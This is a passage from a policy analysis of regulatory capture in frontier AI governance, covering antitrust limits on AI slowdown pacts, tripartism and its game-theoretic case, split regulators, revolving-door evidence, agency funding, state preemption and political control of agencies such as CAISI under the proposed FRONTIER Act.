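The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards, which gives them an opportunity to exclude competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the largest of these companies was not immune from antitrust liability. An AI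 club could similarly adopt a standard that open-weight developers cannot meet. If insurers then covered only its members, the club would control who could enter the market.

Companies might also agree to slow down, which would protect the public if the danger is serious but would also spare the companies the cost of racing. Dario Amodei called for coordinated pacing in September and said it would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that within days of his call, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging a pact to slow AI and citing the companies' public statements as evidence.

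The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models can look like an agreement to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. A safety motive does not by itself make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues, however, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that existing law protects them.

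Officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", and his predecessor Lina Khan sees no reason to exempt AI from existing laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hawley has also rejected an exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

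Whether AI companies need an antitrust waiver depends on what they want to do together. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Developers could exchange details of attacks, failed safeguards and dangerous model behavior on similar terms. The 2014 statement does not cover release dates or the pace of development, where the risk of collusion is greatest. Companies can also collude to do too little about safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required.

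If a slowdown is necessary, it would be safer for a public body to order it, because the companies would then not need to agree among themselves. But antitrust law would not stop them from shaping that order. Since a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for laws that hurt their rivals.

### The four questions for courts, insurers and clubs

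Under liability, no official can block a product, so a developer gains little by courting any one person in advance. It would gain most from a statute that limits damages. If Congress capped them at $1 billion, the expected payment would fall from $200 million to $10 million for the developer facing a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion disaster.

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify under oath, which no auditor in the United States can do. However, a settlement may keep that evidence secret, and employees who fear a lawsuit may avoid writing down their concerns. Confidential ratings by INPO, the US nuclear power operators' self-regulatory body, encourage frankness inside the industry, but the public has to rely on the regulator's own inspections.

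A developer that is sued doesn't choose or pay the judge. It chooses its insurer, but a lenient insurer risks its own money, which is a safeguard as long as the coverage is large. Under the accord, the developer chooses the external auditor, and the developer's board chooses the committee that reads the auditor's report.

Appeals courts can reduce a jury's award, and Congress can change the law behind it, but a signatory to the accord can reject an auditor's findings on its own.

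## Safeguards inside and around a public regulator

Every design discussed so far leaves some decisions to a public body, whether it licenses models, assigns auditors or enforces a company's promises. Legislators have to protect that body from capture too. They can use the same three methods: lower a developer's stake in an official's decision, reward officials for disclosure, and make collusion harder.

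In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of sanctions. An agency starts with persuasion, moves to penalties if a company resists, and suspends or revokes a license only in the worst cases. Each step is a fairly small decision, so a company gains less by influencing it than by influencing a single choice between approval and shutdown. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that companies ignore a maximum penalty that the agency could never politically impose. An AI regulator whose only serious power was to switch off a model with millions of users would have this problem.

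### A third party at the table

A regulator that knows a company well can often fix problems without going to court, but familiarity also makes favors easier. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, or hired many inspectors from the industry. These conditions encourage both useful cooperation and capture. A frontier AI agency would oversee few companies in a single industry from the start.

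Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, tripartism, gives a public-interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to join its negotiations with the company, and to sue or prosecute as the regulator can. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had moved toward such a system for workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany the inspector, receive the report, and bring a case themselves if the inspector wrongly failed to.

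The reasoning starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The company can comply with the spirit of the law or evade it, and the agency can be flexible or punitive. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is punitive |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 4, agency 4 | Company 0, agency 5 |
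| Company evades | Company 5, agency 0 | Company 2, agency 2 |

In a single encounter, the company evades and the agency punishes, so each gets a payoff of 2 when both could have had 4 if they had cooperated. If they meet repeatedly, each can retaliate next time, which makes cooperation possible.

Capture changes what the agency wants. In the article version, *Tripartism* (1991), a captured agency gives weight *α* to the company's payoff and 1 − *α* to its own. Let *T* be the payoff from exploiting a cooperative player (5), *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation (4), *P* the payoff from mutual conflict (2), and *S* the payoff from being exploited (0). The agency's gain from punishing a company that complies is

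*α*(*S* − *R*) + (1 − *α*)(*T* − *R*)

and its gain from punishing a company that evades is

*α*(*P* − *T*) + (1 − *α*)(*P* − *S*)

With these numbers, the two gains are 1 − 5*α* and 2 − 5*α*. If *α* is below 0.2, the agency punishes even companies that comply. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it punishes only evaders, so a company that knows this will comply. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some capture is desirable. Above 0.4, the agency punishes no one, so the company evades the law and collects 5.

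A group with the power to sue can prevent that last outcome. If it punishes the evasion that the agency ignores, the company's payoff is 2 for evading and 4 for complying. Tripartism therefore reduces what a company gains by capturing the agency alone, and makes collusion harder because the company must also win over the group. But if the group also sued companies that complied, they would lose their reason to comply.

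The company may capture the group as well, and a guardian added to watch the group would itself need watching. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the group's position to be contestable. Rival groups compete for the seat, rival candidates compete to lead each group, and all of them can see what the current representative agreed to. The 1991 article gives an example from standard-setting in Australia. A federation of consumer groups could sit on only about 50 technical committees at a time, but it sometimes asked other committees for their drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it might step in.

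The third party can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could defend rules on the quality of cars. For frontier AI, hospitals or the volunteers who maintain widely used software would have a strong interest in preventing cyberattacks. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because no government would show every member of a group the results of a weapons test. A few representatives with security clearances could see them, but rival groups could not check the representatives' work.

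The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give state attorneys general part of this role. A private verifier could refer a developer's violations directly to the attorneys general who opt in. Those attorneys general could also object if a developer blacked out too much of a published report, but the Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether the objection was right.

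Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique, argues that they take too little account of the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so tripartism may not serve the general welfare. The closest evidence comes from electricity regulation, where many American states pay a consumer advocate to challenge utilities' requests for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with an advocate allowed utilities a return on equity about half a percentage point lower than regulators in other states did. States did not create these offices at random, so the politics behind them may explain part of the difference. In Laffont and Tirole's theory, the value of letting watchdogs intervene depends on how effective they are. To be effective, an AI advocate would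 need engineers as well as lawyers.

### Dividing the regulator

Legislators can also split the work among several regulators. Laffont and Martimort show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that giving each regulator different tasks and sources of information can reduce its ability to collude.

In a simplified example, a developer has two secrets, one about its model's training and one about its safeguards. Keeping both is worth $100 million to the developer, but keeping only one is worth $20 million. An official who knew both secrets could demand up to $100 million to hide them. Suppose instead that two officials each know one secret and neither knows what the other will do. Hiding the second secret is worth $80 million if the first stays hidden, but only $20 million if the first is revealed. An official who wants to be sure the developer will accept can therefore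 ask for only $20 million. Rewards of $20 million each, or $40 million in total, would keep both officials honest, compared with $100 million for a single official who knew both secrets.

The result depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that officials make only offers the company would accept whatever its circumstances. The advantage would shrink or disappear if officials took a chance and asked for $80 million. The same would happen if they shared information and acted together, so two offices that answer to the same cabinet secretary are not really separate.

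Separation also has drawbacks. In another model, from *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), having two regulators leaves the company with less profit from its private information but also makes production less efficient. Each agency also needs people who understand frontier models, and such people are scarce. Separate reviews can also delay a developer. If each day of delay costs it $10 million, two 30-day reviews cost $600 million when done one after the other and $300 million when done at the same time.

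A cheaper way to divide the work is by function. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and writes aviation rules. The investigators have no approvals of their own to defend, and they build their reputation by finding out what went wrong. This uses the second lever by rewarding them for disclosure. An AI incident board could work the same way. It would have no power over releases, and so few favors to offer companies.

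The FRONTIER Act only partly separates the offices of the Secretary of Commerce and the Under Secretary. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult them about emergency orders, but can issue, renew or rescind those orders without their agreement.

### What happens when officials change sides

Findings on the revolving door differ, partly because researchers have studied different jobs. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied American patent examiners, many of whom later work for law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other likely employers. The resulting patents were cited less often, which suggests they were lower in quality.

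Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), however, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They found that, on average, the agency got tougher results when its lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against it. They attribute this to lawyers advertising their skill by winning. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Hiring former officials can also spread expertise. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that financial firms became less risky after hiring people from their regulators.

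One plausible explanation for the contrast is that a trial lawyer's victory is public, while a patent examiner's careful refusal does not impress potential employers. If so, an AI agency should publish its evaluators' names and findings wherever security allows. An evaluator who discovered a dangerous flaw could then build a career on it, so the prospect of a job in industry would encourage evaluators to disclose what they find.

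Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking certain jobs, are a weak use of the third lever. Suppose an official could earn an extra $1 million a year at a developer for the ten years before retirement. A one-year ban would cut the total gain from $10 million to $9 million. The ban still makes collusion riskier, because during that year the company may change its mind or the official's successor may discover what happened.

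Officials respond to restrictions on lobbying after they leave government. US law restricts senior federal employees from lobbying their former agencies for a year, and for many of them the restriction applies only above a salary threshold. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao (2022) found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. In the agencies most exposed to the revolving door, they estimated that about a third of regulators gave up pay to avoid the restriction. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules. The restriction would be harder to avoid if it depended on an official's power over a developer instead of on pay.

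### Budgets, insiders, expiry dates and courts

An agency funded by fees may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, in the years before the bank failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years without forcing it to fix them. The bank could also have switched regulators and taken its fees with it. A compulsory levy that a developer could not redirect would remove this form of pressure.

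Public funding gives politicians influence over a regulator. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not threaten its yearly budget. In 2025, Congress nonetheless cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That same year, the bureau's acting director told staff to stop most of their work, which protected funding could not prevent.

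Whistleblowers make collusion harder, because a developer and an official who want to hide a finding must also silence everyone else who knows about it. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in industries where such suits were generally unavailable.

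An AI law must also specify which reports by employees it protects. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticizes the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, for protecting only those who report violations of federal law. Dangerous work on AI may be legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect those who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

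A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. This reduces what the industry can gain from capture, because a temporary favor is worth less than a permanent one. But the effect depends on what expires. Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, so if an agency's power to inspect is due to expire, the industry can end it by preventing a vote on renewal. If the preemption of state law is due to expire, the industry has to persuade Congress to renew it. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft's preemption would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

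A law can lapse for reasons unrelated to whether it works. The federal program for securing high-risk chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and inspections stopped. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), political objections to the cybersecurity agency CISA helped delay long-term renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. A safer design would let extraordinary powers over AI expire but make basic reporting duties permanent.

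As with licensing, courts mostly hear challenges to decisions that hurt a developer. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Judicial review therefore does little against an agency that favors industry by doing nothing. Legislators can change this by writing a clear duty to act into the statute and letting someone other than the developer sue when officials ignore it. Bullock also wants the statute to spell out enforcement powers, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws.

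### Governments that can test for themselves

None of these safeguards helps much if officials cannot understand what a developer shows them. Three public bodies are building that ability:

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None of its own; developers cooperate voluntarily |
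| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024; $100 million a year proposed in the June 2026 draft | None of its own; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, who also work on other parts of AI policy | Through the European Commission, can demand information and access; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

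The European Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026, so there is little enforcement record to judge. The British institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart has had, but developers can refuse to cooperate with either. Both therefore face the pressure METR described, to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate.

How much a test can reveal also depends on the testers' access to the model. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) notes that national AI institutes often get more limited access than companies' own testers. He proposes weighting hours of testing by access, with illustrative weights of 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the customer interface. A thousand hours of testing through that interface would then count as 200. Without such an adjustment, a developer could cite a government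 test as reassurance even though the testers had seen very little.

CAISI has a weak legal foundation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorized it. The June draft would have authorized it and provided $100 million a year for three years. That $300 million total is 3 percent of the minimum a company must spend over three years to count as a "very large frontier developer" under the FRONTIER Act. Checking a model costs far less than building one, so a regulator doesn't have to match a developer's spending, but it must still compete for some of the same engineers.

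Bullock argues that governments should start building this expertise early, because they cannot build it in the first few months of a crisis. Government evaluators could also repeat a private auditor's tests, which would make collusion harder.

### State laws above a federal floor

In a federal country, state governments can act as a second set of regulators. The dispute in the United States is whether Congress should set a single standard that replaces state rules or a floor that states may exceed. The White House favors a single standard. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

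Concern about capture can support either state AI laws or federal preemption of them. Supporters of state laws point out that one federal regulator gives the industry a single target. Supporters of preemption reply that many different rules raise fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But most of these do not concern frontier developers, and Bullock identifies only three state frontier safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois. CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is of little use for measuring compliance costs.

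Adding state regulators to a federal one makes it less likely that capture leaves developers under weak rules, but more likely that they face a needlessly strict one. Suppose each regulator has a 30 percent chance of being captured and becoming too weak. If a federal regulator and three states act independently, and developers follow the strictest of the four, the chance that all four are too weak is less than 1 percent. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of adopting a harmful, needlessly strict rule, the chance that at least one does so rises from 10 percent with one regulator to 34 percent with four. The real benefit of adding states is smaller than this calculation implies, because the same companies lobby all of them.

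States may also be more lenient than the federal government. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared federal and state examiners who took turns inspecting the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often. A state may be lenient with a bank that employs its voters, and California has similar reasons to protect AI companies. This evidence supports keeping a federal regulator but doesn't justify abolishing the state ones, because a federal floor would still apply where a state was too lenient.

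Bullock accepts that federal agencies have far more capacity than states, and he would trade the three state safety laws for a strong federal system. But he thinks the June draft would do more harm than good because it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Courts might apply that phrase to any law a developer could obey only by changing how it trains a model, including some laws that protect children from chatbots. The draft would also stop states from responding to dangers that appear in the next three years.

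The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would allow "more protective" state laws even in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that this raises the question of who decides which laws qualify. A state might require faster incident reports but fewer audits than the federal law. If the Department of Commerce made the comparison, developers could lobby it to strike down the state law. Courts would be harder to influence, and comparing each duty separately would leave less to argue about.

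### When politicians control the regulator

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the worry that political leaders will use an AI regulator for their own purposes. Remedies for this danger can conflict with remedies for industry capture. Close presidential control may protect an agency from companies, but it also makes the president's wishes more important than the evidence.

Such control can reach beyond federal agencies, as it did with a Utah bill in 2026. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. It passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports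 that the bill died in the Senate and does not mention any developer asking for the letter. The president's preference for light regulation is enough to explain the letter, so a ban on gifts or industry jobs would have made no difference.

Federal commissions with members from both parties are supposed to resist this kind of pressure. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast reports that in July 2026 the remaining commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules may override state AI laws such as Colorado's. Republicans would probably have won the vote anyway, but no commissioner was left to publish a dissent that courts and legislators could have used to challenge the reasoning.

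Political control can also make capture easier, because a company needs to persuade only one person. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. They also cite a *New York Times* account of a Commerce Department investigation into Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Commerce agents had worked on the case for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove improper influence. Commerce would also oversee frontier developers under the FRONTIER Act.

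CAISI is in the same position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Mehta describes its new mission as putting innovation first. The June draft would have written CAISI into law but let the Secretary choose its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A fixed term for the director would help, if courts allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss officials. Requiring CAISI to publish its technical findings before the Secretary acts on them would be safer from legal challenge, and although the Secretary could still overrule the experts, the public would be able to see when that happened.

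Legislators could also commit to some responses in advance. Mehta proposes safeguards that tighten automatically when a model crosses a preannounced danger threshold, so that nobody has to make an unpopular decision in a crisis. Politicians can still change the thresholds. He notes that US officials tightened the rules for designating financial companies as systemically important in 2023 and proposed reversing some of those changes in 2026. Complete independence from politicians would be undesirable anyway, because voters should be able to change a policy they dislike, and an agency that ignored politicians would hear mostly from the developers it met every week.

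### The four questions for a public agency

Graduated penalties leave a developer with little at stake in most regulatory decisions. The regulator's power to stop a dangerous model needs the most protection, including a requirement to publish its reasons when it refuses to use that power.

Government evaluators can gather their own information only if the law gives them access. The EU has such a law, while Britain and the United States still depend largely on developers' consent. Sharing evaluators' findings with state attorneys general or a public advocate with security clearance would prevent one department from controlling what everyone else knows.

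Developers can help elect the president who chooses the head of a public agency. Funding the agency through a levy that companies must pay regardless of its decisions would prevent them from withholding money when they dislike a decision, but Congress could still cut the funding.

In the United States, the president, Congress and the courts can all overrule a federal regulator, and a developer can appeal to each of them. States with the right to enforce stricter rules are the main check on a regulator that does too little, and federal preemption would remove that check.
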